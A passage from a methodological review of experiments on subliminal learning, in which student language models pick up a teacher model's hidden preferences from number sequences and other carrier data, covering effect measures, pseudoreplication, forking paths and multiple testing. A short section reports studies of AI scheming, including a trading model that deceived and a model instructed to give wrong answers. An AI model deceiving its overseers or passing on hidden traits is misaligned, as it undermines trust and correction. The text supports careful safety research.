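Comparing each student only with the untrained model would give an average effect of 15.3 points, but about a third of that is unrelated to the teacher's particular animal.

The tape experiment has the same design, with two kinds of message and two kinds of test. Scores improved in all four combinations, and the experimenters found no sign of extra improvement when the test matched the message.

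A full table requires much more testing as the number of traits grows, since 30 traits make 900 cells. The researcher therefore proposes leaving some cells empty, as long as every diagonal cell is filled and the other filled cells overlap enough to estimate the student and trait effects. Testing each of 30 students on its own trait and four others would fill 150 cells, which would be enough for a trial. The researcher also recommends training a control student but leaving it out of the calculation, because it has no trait of its own and so no diagonal cell.

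The researcher tried the method on Pythia models with 410 million parameters, which have not learned to hold a conversation. Steering vectors pushed the teachers towards business, politics or entertainment. The training data consisted of 10,000 questions, each with two existing answers that the teachers had not written. The researcher checked which answer became more probable when the steering vector was on, then trained the student to prefer that answer. A classifier measured how far the student's writing leaned towards each of the three subjects.

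For behaviour, γ was 0.149, with a 95% interval from 0.061 to 0.238. A separate measure, based on the students' internal activity, gave 0.284, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.540. Both results are evidence of specific transfer, but the interval for behaviour is probably too narrow because it is based on many pieces of text from only three students.

A positive γ also doesn't show that the trait was hidden. If the owl teacher's data openly praised owls, the owl score on the diagonal would rise too. In this trial, the data were ordinary answers in English, and a teacher steered towards entertainment may have favoured answers that mention films. The method separates specific transfer from general drift, but showing that the trait was hidden still requires testing whether it can be detected in the data.

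The second trial used only the entertainment trait and five versions of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. The table's rows and columns were teachers and students from the five versions, so the diagonal contained the pairs with the same starting point. According to a theory from Cloud's group, those pairs should do best. The results were mixed. Only two of the five versions seemed able to teach and learn the trait well, and data from one of those two taught students from all five versions better than data from the other versions did. Averaged over the whole table, γ peaked after 4,000 training steps and then declined. One would also expect data to work on students from every starting point if it contained a readable clue.

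### When a related trait gains more

The calculation treats everything off the diagonal as background. That works for owls and dolphins if a preference for owls has no particular effect on a model's preference for dolphins, but it works less well for similar traits. Zhao and Zhong found that when a teacher preferred emerald, its student's preference for green could increase more than its preference for emerald.

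They built tables of 30 traits by 30 traits under 30 conditions, which differed in the model, the kind of trait, the carrier data and the training method. Their score is a log-probability gain, averaged over ten questions:

gain = log(probability after training / probability before training)

A gain of 1 means the answer has become about 2.7 times as probable. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, at least one trait that gained more was from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of red or a city in the same part of the world.

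The teacher's own trait came first in 222 of the 900 cases. It was compared with 29 other traits each time, so it would have come first in about 30 cases by chance. Students do tend to acquire their teacher's trait in particular, but they often acquire related traits even more strongly.

The student of a vermilion-loving teacher is an extreme case. Red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all rose by similar amounts during the first 50 steps. By the end of training, red had gained 10.89 relative to the control student, which made it about 54,000 times as probable. Scarlet had gained 6.21, and vermilion had gained only 0.16, which made it less than 1.2 times as probable. A researcher who asked only about vermilion would have concluded that almost nothing had passed to the student.

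Related traits can also make γ too small. Suppose an eagle replaces the wolf in the invented table, and the students of the owl and eagle teachers each name the other teacher's bird 6 points more often than the table shows. The off-diagonal average rises from 5.3 to 7.3, so γ falls from 10 to 8, even though each student still names its own teacher's bird as often as before.

To examine related traits separately, Zhao and Zhong removed the student and trait effects from each table by subtracting each cell's row and column averages and adding back the average of the whole table. Then they left out the diagonal and compared pairs of traits from the same group with pairs from different groups. Same-group pairs scored higher in all 30 conditions, by amounts ranging from a negligible 0.031 to 5.840.

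The confusion-matrix method could be improved by using only distant traits as background and reporting the gain for related traits separately. The background for the owl would then include the dolphin but not the eagle. Researchers would need to fix the groups before looking at the results, because otherwise they could improve γ by moving any animal that weakened it into the related group.

The timing of the test also matters. Zhao and Zhong measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of distinct patterns needed to describe a table. For colours it was 1.09 after 43 steps, so the 30 students were changing in almost the same way but by different amounts. After 471 steps it was 4.74. Early tests would therefore show mostly drift that the students shared, while later tests could show that a related colour had become dominant, as happened with vermilion.

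### Counting the answers

All these comparisons depend on which answers count. A search for "wolf" misses the wolverines. Nief and colleagues also report that students of teachers that prefer dragonflies often prefer bees, and they consider it unclear how to score such answers. If related traits do change together, some of these answers may be a real effect of the teacher's preference.

A simple search can also count too much. A search for "eagle" matches "beagle", and a search for "dragon" matches "dragonfly". Both the dragon and the dragonfly were among the ten animals in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by matching whole words. They also include plurals and synonyms, so "lupine" counts as a wolf, though "wolverine" would not.

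A control student cancels some of these errors but not others. If both students output "beagle" equally often, subtracting one score from the other removes the error. If only the wolf teacher's student outputs "wolverine", the comparison underestimates how much that student has changed. In a confusion matrix, counting "dragonfly" as "dragon" would put the dragonfly teacher's success in an off-diagonal cell as well as the diagonal one, which would reduce γ.

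A larger problem is that training can change whether the student answers the question at all. Van der Weijden and colleagues had a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, sort the answers into valid ones, refusals and others. The untrained Qwen model and the control student gave valid answers to about 99% of the animal questions. For students trained on data from animal-loving teachers, the figure was about 50%. The judge classed the rest as "other", including some that expressed the trait in the wrong format. Nief and colleagues give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of how such a student may talk.

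The control student shows that training on numbers did not by itself cause this fall in valid answers. But because of the fall, the measured size of the effect depends on how the experimenter counts answers. Suppose an owl teacher's student gives 5,000 answers, of which 2,500 are valid. It names the owl in 1,000 of the valid answers and mentions owls in 750 of the invalid ones. The control student's answers are almost all valid, and it names the owl in 10% of the valid ones.

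| Rule for counting | Owl teacher's student | Difference from control student |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers naming the owl, out of all answers | 20% | 10 points |
| Any answer mentioning the owl, out of all answers | 35% | 25 points |
| Valid answers naming the owl, out of valid answers | 40% | 30 points |

The last rule discards half of one student's answers and almost none of the other's. Training influenced which answers were kept, so the rule selects data after the fact, much like dropping participants because of their awareness scores. Reporting the valid, invalid and refused answers for both students would show how much the choice of rule matters.

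Invalid answers could also help explain why the elephant, dog and tiger seemed to lose popularity. Suppose the control student names the dog in 10% of its answers. A student with the same preference for dogs that gives a valid answer only half the time might name the dog in about 5%. Counting how often it names other animals would show whether they had all become rarer too.

For politicians, by contrast, Qwen refused to name a favourite less often after training on trait data than before, when it refused in about 20 to 25% of answers. With fewer refusals, every politician could be named more often, so a small rise for one of them might not reflect a preference. The drop in refusals alone would add almost nothing to Trump's score, because the control student hardly ever named him even when it did answer.

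Some experimenters use multiple-choice questions instead of free answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, which has a judge model score number sequences, gives its students five options: the three target animals (cat, lion and panda) and two distractors (phoenix and penguin). The distractors lower the chance that a student choosing at random would pick a given target from 33% to 20%. A fixed list makes answers easy to count, but it can hide a preference for a similar animal that isn't listed. If a teacher prefers wolves, for example, its student might answer "wolverine" to an open question but choose "wolf" when "wolverine" isn't an option.

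Zhao and Zhong instead measure the probability that the student gives to each of the 30 possible answers, so they can detect a change even in an answer that the student never writes. But their score can make changes in tiny probabilities look important. An answer that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand gains 6.9, while one that goes from 10% to 40% gains only 1.4, although the second change would be far easier to notice in conversation. Zhao and Zhong therefore repeated the ranking using the final probabilities, and related traits still often ranked above the teacher's own.

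## Effect size and the number of independent observations

Priming effects in people are usually small, while some effects in student models are large enough to see without a statistical test. Researchers running small studies are therefore less likely to be wrong about whether the largest model effects exist. But they can still badly overestimate how precisely they have measured an effect if they count a model's thousands of answers to the same questions as independent observations.

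### How large priming effects are

*Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) pooled experiments from 1983 to 2006 in which a masked prime was related in meaning to the target. When people sorted targets into categories, as they did in Tübingen, the average effect size was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.00). When people read a word aloud or decided whether a string of letters was a word, the average was 0.47 (0.36 to 0.59).

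These numbers seem large for effects of a few milliseconds because Van den Bussche's group divided the average priming effect by its standard deviation across participants. This is the same as dividing t by the square root of the number of participants. Each participant's effect is already an average over many trials, which removes much of the noise in single key presses. The 1998 number experiment by Dehaene and colleagues has an effect size of about 1.8 on this scale, although its d′ for a single trial is only 0.29. Running more trials per person would raise the effect size without making the primes any more powerful.

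In the reading and word-recognition tasks, effects tended to be smaller in larger experiments, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. Published results averaged 0.50 and unpublished ones 0.22, but with only eight unpublished results the difference was not significant. The categorisation experiments showed no such pattern.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies of a different kind of outcome, such as how much money people share after reading religious words. On average, primed people differed from a control group by 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37). About 84% of the effects came from visible primes, so this is mostly evidence about social priming. The average for subliminal primes was similar, at 0.41.

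Dai's group then tried several corrections for unpublished studies, with very different results.

| Method | Estimated d |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| PEESE | 0.29 |
| Selection model: non-significant results go missing | 0.27 |
| PET | 0.15 |
| Worst case: significant results are 10,000 times as likely to appear | 0.14 |
| Selection model: everything except significant positive results goes missing | 0.03 |
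| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

PET and PEESE plot each effect against its standard error, or the square of it, and extend the line to where the standard error would be zero. The two selection models assume severe publication bias. Dai and colleagues prefer the one that gives 0.27, because their data include negative effects, which should be rare if only positive results get published. That is a reasonable argument against the most extreme one-sided bias, but with milder one-sided bias the true average could still be well below 0.27.

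Only 13 effects came from preregistered studies, in which researchers fixed their plans in advance. Dai's group considers that too few to overturn the rest, but the 95% interval for those 13 effects, −0.20 to 0.24, excludes the uncorrected average.

Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical blog post, objects to calling such an effect robust and notes that the meta-analysis gives no prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall. The variances that Dai's group reports imply a range of roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The true effect in a new priming experiment could therefore be anywhere from moderate in the wrong direction to very large in the right direction.

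### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose a prime has a true effect of d = 0.3, and an experimenter tests 30 people with the prime and 30 without it. The standard error of d is about 0.26, so only an estimate above roughly 0.5 will be statistically significant. The experiment has about a 21% chance of producing one. If journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, the published effects will average about 0.65, more than twice the true effect, even if every experimenter is honest.

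With 175 people in each group, power rises to 80% and the average published effect falls to 0.34. Replication Index notes that many classic priming experiments had only 20 to 40 people per group.

This kind of exaggeration is serious only when an effect is small compared with its standard error, so it cannot explain the largest results in models, such as the gap for Donald Trump, 0.06% against 78%, in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues. Nief and colleagues report that the share naming the eagle rose from 4.7% in the untrained model to 71.9% in the student, and the share naming the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. Those are the best results from several LoRA ranks, so they are probably a little too high, but a less lucky choice of ranks would not have reduced the effects to zero.

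By a standard conversion, a d of 0.37 is equivalent to raising an answer's frequency from 20% to about 33%, and the change for Trump is equivalent to a d of about 4.7. This comparison between people and models is rough because d describes variation among people, while the percentages describe variation among answers from a few student models.

Small effects are as easy to exaggerate in models as in people. If an experiment compares five students of an owl teacher with five control students, and the standard deviation in each group is 6 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points. A difference then has to reach almost 9 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 4 points, every significant estimate will be more than double that. Some published effects are this small. In the paraphrase experiment by Gisler's group, preference for the wolf rose by 2.1 points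 and for the owl by 3.6.

### Percentage points and odds

The simplest measure of transmission is the difference in percentage points between the student and the control student. Van der Weijden's group instead uses the log-odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it, and

log-odds ratio = ln( [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] )

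where p₁ is the student's rate and p₀ the control student's. If the rate goes from 20% to 39%, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.64, and the log-odds ratio is 0.94. A value of 0 means no change.

| Change in rate | Percentage points | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% to 78% | 78 | About 8.6 |
| 20% to 39% | 19 | 0.94 |
| 0.06% to 0.6% | 0.5 | 2.31 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 1.65 |

The first change is about four times as large as the second in percentage points and nine times as large in log-odds.

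Percentage points can make a change in a rare behaviour look trivial. If a model gives dangerous advice in 0.6% of its answers instead of 0.06%, the increase is only about half a percentage point, but a service that gives a million answers a day would give 6,000 dangerous ones instead of 600. Changes near the top of the scale also look small in percentage points. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests complies with one fifth as many as a model that refuses 95%.

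Log-odds ratios, like the log-probability gains that Zhao and Zhong use, have the opposite problem. A rise from 0.06% to 0.6% scores more than twice as high as a rise from 20% to 39%. Log-odds ratios are also unstable when the starting rate is very low. A rate of 0.06% is three answers in 5,000. If the control student had named Trump once, the log-odds ratio would have been about 9.8, and if it had named him six times, about 8.0, while the difference would have stayed at 78 percentage points.

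Van der Weijden and colleagues warn that the ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. This affects their conclusion that preferences for politicians pass on more strongly than preferences for animals. They chose some of the politicians because the model rarely named them, so part of the difference may come from low starting rates.

Simple ratios are even harder to interpret. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports students that name the cat about 20 times as often as the original model. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 2% or from 4% to 80%. If a paper gives both rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

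### Thirty thousand answers from six students

All these measures need an estimate of their error, and the usual evaluation seems to offer plenty of data. At 5,000 answers per student, six students give 30,000. If they name the owl in 20% of those answers, the textbook standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 30,000) = 0.0023

or 0.23 percentage points. This calculation treats every answer as a separate experiment. But one student's answers all come from the same training run, and if that run happened to produce an unusually strong preference for owls, all 5,000 answers will reflect it. Taking one person's temperature 5,000 times is similarly a poor way to find out the average temperature of a population.

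Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. It divides the number of answers by a design effect:

effective sample size = total answers / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Here n is the number of answers per student and ρ (rho) is the within-student correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between students. With ρ = 0.1 and n = 5,000, the design effect is about 501. The 30,000 answers then carry about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.2 points, more than 20 times the textbook figure.

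Even a correlation of 0.1 would fit six students who differ widely in how often they name the owl: in 4, 12, 16, 20, 29 and 39% of their answers. Treating these percentages as six observations gives an average of 20% with a standard error of 5.1 points, close to the formula's result. With so few observations, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 33%. The textbook calculation would give an interval from 19.5% to 20.5%, which contains only one of the six students' percentages.

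Collecting more answers hardly helps.

| Students | Answers from each | Total answers | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 55 | 5.4 points |
| 6 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 60 | 5.2 points |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 550 | 1.7 points |

Training sixty students is practical when the models are small. Van der Weijden's group ran about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed in roughly 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or about half an hour per combination.

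Psychologists avoid the same mistake in priming experiments by averaging each participant's trials. The 18 people in Tübingen count as 18 observations, even though each did 256 trials. Work on models is less consistent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, for instance, calculates 95% intervals for some of its rates by treating 500 answers as the observations. Such an interval describes how much the rate would change if the researchers asked the same student again, but leaves out the variation from training another student.

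### New data or only new training

Even six students may not be six independent observations, because they may have learned from the same data. In the reproduction, the five students for each trait did, and their training seeds changed only the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data matters much more than the training seed.

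*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests a possible reason. It treats the teacher as something like a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. Two datasets can then have similar statistics without both giving a student that preference, so a fresh sample from the same teacher might transmit it much better or worse than the last one.

If σ_D is the standard deviation between datasets and σ_T is the standard deviation between students trained on the same dataset, the average over D datasets with T students each has

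standard error = √(σ_D²/D + σ_T²/(D × T))

Only a larger D reduces the first term. Suppose σ_D is 10 percentage points and σ_T is 4. The table compares the true error in estimating the teacher's typical effect with the error that a researcher would calculate, on average, from the spread of the results.

| Design | Calculated standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 5 students | 1.8 points | 10.2 points |
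| 1 dataset, 50 students | 0.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 5 datasets, 1 student each | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |

The first and last designs use the same amount of training, but the last is twice as precise and gives a valid estimate of its error. With a single dataset, the researcher cannot tell how large σ_D is.

One dataset is still enough for some purposes. A company that has bought a file of training data can find out what that file will do to its model by training several students on it. But a researcher who claims that owl-loving teachers pass on their preference needs several files from such a teacher, and also needs several teachers if the claim covers those that acquired the preference in different ways. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has five teachers, each fine-tuned with a different recipe, and three students for each recipe.

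The same paper compares 11 small models and finds that the preference for dogs passes on more strongly when the teacher's first numbers are less varied, with a correlation of −0.77. The comparison includes 165 students, three for each of five recipes on each model, but the right unit here is the model, so the correlation rests on 11 points. Its 95% interval would run from roughly −0.9 to −0.3.

Having only one dataset per trait barely weakens the reproduction's main conclusion. A quirk of one file is unlikely to explain a 78-point gap, especially when several other preferences also passed to the students. The single dataset matters more for the surprising results, such as the apparent fall in popularity of the elephant, dog and tiger. Each of those three results could come from a chance quirk in one file, and all five students trained on that file would then show the same result.

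### Error bars for model evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard advice for testing language models. Miller treats the questions as a sample from all the questions that might have been asked. If a model answers each question several times, the researcher should average the scores for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, the researcher should use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group. On one reading test, clustering made the standard error three times as large. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

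This advice is about measuring one finished model. When researchers test whether a kind of training data passes on a trait, the training and the data are further sources of error. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the right grouping depends on how researchers sampled the cases and assigned the treatment. In subliminal learning, the treatment is the teacher's trait, and all students trained on the same dataset receive it together, so the dataset is usually the right group.

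However, ordinary clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8 to 12% of the time. Few experiments on subliminal learning have 50 datasets per trait.

With five or six datasets, it is simpler to average the answers for each dataset and calculate an interval from those averages using the t-distribution, which widens the interval to account for the small sample. Van der Weijden's group uses this method, but across training seeds rather than datasets. Nief's group calculates across its six datasets but draws bands of 1.96 standard errors, the multiplier for large samples. With six datasets, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, and bands of 1.96 would contain the true average only about 89% of the time. The control students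 need several datasets too, because an unusual control dataset would distort the difference just as much.

Repeating the experiment with different traits also provides new datasets. Van der Weijden and colleagues treat each animal as one replication and sensibly base their claims on the overall pattern. But their ten animals include both the lion and the tiger, and Zhao and Zhong found that related traits often rise together. If the ten animals' results had an average pairwise correlation of 0.2, they would provide only as much information as fewer than four independent replications.

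## Choices of traits, settings and analyses

Correct error bars don't help much if researchers try twenty animals as the trait and report only the one that worked. Since about 2011, psychologists have paid much more attention to how badly this kind of selection can mislead, even when nobody means to cheat and every decision looks reasonable.

### How a 5% error rate becomes 61%

A significance test at the 5% level should give a false positive in only 5% of experiments where no effect exists. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when researchers make a few choices after seeing their data. The experiments started with 20 observations per group, all drawn from the same bell curve, so every significant result was a false positive. Each row of the table comes from 15,000 samples.

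| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or look for a gender difference in the effect | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and leave one out | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

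They also did this with real people. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger by birth date (p = 0.040), which a song cannot cause. The full account explains how they got this result. They had tested 34 students, included a third song, asked about ten other things in the questionnaire, and checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

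Researchers have similar freedom in priming experiments because they must decide which response times to discard. In about 30 articles from one journal, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs for "too slow" ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 ms. If responses usually take 500 ms, a single response of 4,000 ms in 128 trials raises a participant's average by 27 ms, more than twice the priming effect measured in Tübingen.

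### One analysis can still have many paths

Psychologists use the term p-hacking for running many analyses and reporting those that reach significance. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described how a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have an inflated error rate, if different data would have led to a different analysis. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would not transform it in a repeat of the study where it was not skewed.

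Something similar can happen with student models. Suppose a researcher notices that half of a student's answers are not valid animal names and decides to count only the valid ones. If 95% had been valid, the researcher would have counted every answer. Both rules are defensible, and the researcher runs only one test and reports it honestly. But if the rule that gives the stronger result also tends to seem more sensible after the researcher has seen the answers, this procedure will produce false positives more than 5% of the time when there is no effect.

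Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, prefers the term "forking paths" to "p-hacking" because "p-hacking" may unfairly suggest bad intent and lead honest researchers to assume their own work is fine. Published code can't rule out forking paths, because it shows only what the researchers did with the data they had, and they might have analyzed other data differently.

### Nine choices in a transmission experiment

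An experiment on subliminal learning requires at least nine decisions, and two published studies made most of them differently.

| Choice | van der Weijden and colleagues | Gisler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Ten animals, plus actors and politicians | Five animals |
| Carrier data | Number sequences and chess moves | Paraphrased sentences |
| Filter | Format rules | Judge's score above 0.95, and word lists for unrelated sentences |
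| Teacher's prompt | Love for the target, with an instruction to fill answers with it | The same |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning method | LoRA at rank 8 | OpenAI's training service |
| Training length | 3 passes through the data | 10 passes |
| Evaluation questions | 50, with 100 answers each | 50, with 200 answers each |
| Main score | Log-odds ratio | Difference in percentage points |

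A higher sampling temperature makes a model pick less likely words more often, so its text is more varied. If each of the nine choices had only two reasonable options, there would be 2⁹ = 512 versions of the experiment. Some choices, such as the LoRA rank or the wording of a prompt, can change how much of the trait passes to the student, while others, such as the scoring rule, change only the measured size of the effect.

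Trying another version of an experiment is also far easier with models than with people, because a researcher using a small model can train another student model instead of recruiting new participants. Readers may never hear about the runs that failed.

### Twenty traits and no effect

Suppose a researcher tests 20 traits, none of which passes to the student. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

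1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A researcher who reports only the significant trait therefore has a 64% chance of having one to report. That figure includes falls as well as rises in preference for the teacher's favourite animal. If only a rise counts as transmission, each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the overall chance drops to 40%.

Real tests are rarely independent. If researchers compare all 20 students with one control student that happens to name very few birds, several bird preferences may seem to transfer at once. Dependence between tests makes it more likely that an experiment has no false alarms, but any that occur tend to come in groups, which can look like a pattern.

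The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A result then needs a p-value below 0.0025 with 20 traits, or below 0.01 with the five animals in the paraphrase experiment. The dolphin and eagle results pass easily, the elephant result also passes (p = 0.002), and the wolf result does not (p = 0.026). Such corrections work only if the number of tests is known. Simmons and colleagues reject them as a remedy for undisclosed flexibility because nobody can say how many hidden choices contributed to a result.

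Hidden attempts can't explain an effect as large as the one for Donald Trump, but they can still inflate the estimate of its size.

Suppose the true effect is 10 percentage points in every setting and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. If a researcher tries several settings and reports the best, the expected result is

expected best = true effect + c × standard error

where c is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The best of ten settings will therefore show an effect of about 17.7 points on average, and the best of twenty about 19.3. If the researcher repeats the winning setting with fresh data, the effect should fall back to about 10. When the settings really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine, but a repeat will usually still be less impressive.

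Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured this kind of drop in a different use of language models, answering surveys in place of people. Eighty-five people had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins then had models simulate the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions appeared. The simulated correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78. One setting gave 0.24, close to the human correlation, but −0.18 when he raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5.

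Cummins also split the 85 people into halves and looked for the setting that came closest to the human correlation in one half. That setting was off by 0.003 in that half but by 0.381 in the other.

Much of that drop may come from the small human sample, since two random halves of the real data typically differed by 0.24. In another test, based on a published study and 500 people, the best setting's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804 on new people. Choosing the highest-scoring setting is much less risky when the test is precise. But scores in that test still ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 settings that gave usable results, so a researcher who tried just one could have concluded that the simulation worked well or badly.

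### How papers chose their animals

According to van der Weijden and colleagues, the original paper on subliminal learning gives no protocol for choosing traits beyond the animals and trees in its main experiments. Readers therefore can't tell how typical the chosen traits are, though this doesn't show that Cloud's group tried others and hid them.

The reproduction partly addresses the worry. It reused the original code and the ten animals from one of the original charts, which left few choices open, and it still found the effect. It also reported the disappointing results, including three animals that became less popular and a model that learned almost nothing.

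Van der Weijden and colleagues used a written rule to choose the new traits. They asked the models for their favourite actors and politicians, then took two names from the most common answers, two from the middle and two from the rarest. They also wanted people from several parts of the world, and they acknowledge that this brought in their own judgment. Choosing the names at random would have avoided the need for that judgment.

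Gisler and colleagues openly used their earlier results to choose which animals to test with hostile sentences, and tested only dolphins and eagles, the two strongest cases. Because they generated new data for the hostile test, this selection does not inflate its results. If anything, both effects should have shrunk a little, but the eagle's grew. The selection does limit how widely the finding applies, because hostile sentences that failed to block two strong preferences might still block a weak one, such as the preference for elephants.

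### When one case is enough

Researchers can reply that they claimed only that subliminal learning is possible. One solid case is enough to refute the statement that number sequences never carry a preference, no matter how many other animal preferences failed to transfer.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape research relied on striking cases, and the field collapsed. The most famous ape, a chimpanzee named Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers took this as evidence of real language, but they had not worked out how often such apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee,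 Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

One chimpanzee that really formed sentences would have shown that chimpanzees can, but "water bird" did not settle the question because people had picked it out of a mass of signing and nobody could test it again. The defence that one example is enough to show an effect exists fails in the same way if a paper reports the best of many undisclosed runs and never repeats it on new data.

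A single case can show that something happens, but not that it usually does. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of deception by a trading model, which presented its result as an existence proof and made no claim about how likely the behaviour was in practice. They complain that later writers often drop such caveats. Likewise, the finding that a preference for owls can pass through numbers is little help to a company estimating how often its own training data carry something harmful. A single case also cannot support a sweeping negative claim, such as that filtering never works.

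Their other criticisms fit subliminal learning less well. They say many studies of scheming lack control conditions, but experiments on subliminal learning have had control students from the start. They also object that some models "schemed" only because the researchers had told them to. In one study, the system prompt told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. In subliminal learning, only the teacher is told to love owls, so obedience can't explain the student's answers.

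Some safety researchers argue that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a danger should not change how people assess the evidence for it. This seems right, and a company can still reasonably take precautions against a risk it considers 20% likely, as long as it doesn't call the risk proven.

### A study that reported all 48 experiments

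*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) is an example of non-selective reporting. Kim and Choi tested whether a trait can reach a student that never trains on a teacher's text. The student, a small Llama or Qwen model, writes eight lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. A judge model that prefers a certain animal, such as elephants, scores each list by the probability it assigns to that list. Training then makes the student more likely to write lists like those that scored above the average of the eight. The student learns from its own writing and one score per list, and the format rules exclude animal names.

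The researchers ran 48 experiments, one for each combination of two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In each experiment, they trained pairs of copies of the student from the same starting weights. One copy had a judge that preferred the first animal (such as the elephant), and the other had a judge that preferred the second (such as the tiger). They measured how far the two copies moved apart in the relative probability they gave the two animals' names.

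They excluded 2 of the 48 because the untrained student followed the format less than half the time. They checked this before any judge had scored anything, so the exclusions could not depend on whether the trait transferred.

With 46 tests left, some would succeed by chance, so Kim and Choi controlled the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those declared positive. The usual method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that satisfies

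p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / 46

where k is its position in the list. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as positive. In this study, 17 experiments passed, the last with a p-value of 0.018 against a limit of 0.0185. On average, less than one of the 17 should be false. The paper's own criterion allows a rate of 10% and adds one more. In all 18, the student moved in its judge's direction. A stricter correction, which makes no assumption about how the tests are related, leaves 10.

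The table of results includes the other 28 experiments, so readers can see that the effect often failed to appear and was small when it did. A typical positive result changed the relative probability of the two animal names by several per cent. In 12 of the experiments, Kim and Choi looked for a change in the animal that students actually named, and no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

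The researchers still had some flexibility in how many pairs of students they used. Every experiment began with eight pairs, but 35 experiments received more, up to 28 in total. The researchers say they added pairs where measurements taken before training suggested that eight might miss the effect. Adding them wherever the first results looked promising would have repeated one of the practices in the 2011 simulation.

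Readers can check how much this mattered because the paper also analyses the added pairs alone. In that analysis, 11 of the 35 experiments still met the criterion, all in the judge's direction, and 27 had a positive average. For one comparison of otters and beavers, the first eight pairs gave an effect of 0.038 (p = 0.031), which many papers would have reported as a success, but the next 12 pairs averaged −0.001. For a comparison of warblers and slugs, the effect rose from an unconvincing 0.018 in the first pairs to 0.091 in the added ones.

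In two experiments, Kim and Choi also trained students on the average of the two judges' scores, which removed the difference in preference and kept everything else the same, and the transfer disappeared. This result is harder to attribute to lucky choices than another significant p-value would be, because the experiments tested the supposed cause directly.

The paper's results on rude, harsh and persuasive judges are less secure. These 12 experiments had 40 pairs each, and six showed a significant shift at the planned endpoint of 80 training steps. Two of those six shifts were in the opposite direction to the judge's preference. For example, a judge that favored rudeness made one student's description of itself more polite. Kim and Choi also highlight a student that became ruder after 32 steps, but that shift was no longer significant at step 80. They tested nine points in training and corrected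 for all nine within each experiment, but not across the 12 experiments. The result at step 32 is a good reason to run a new experiment with that step as its endpoint.

### Fixing the choices in advance

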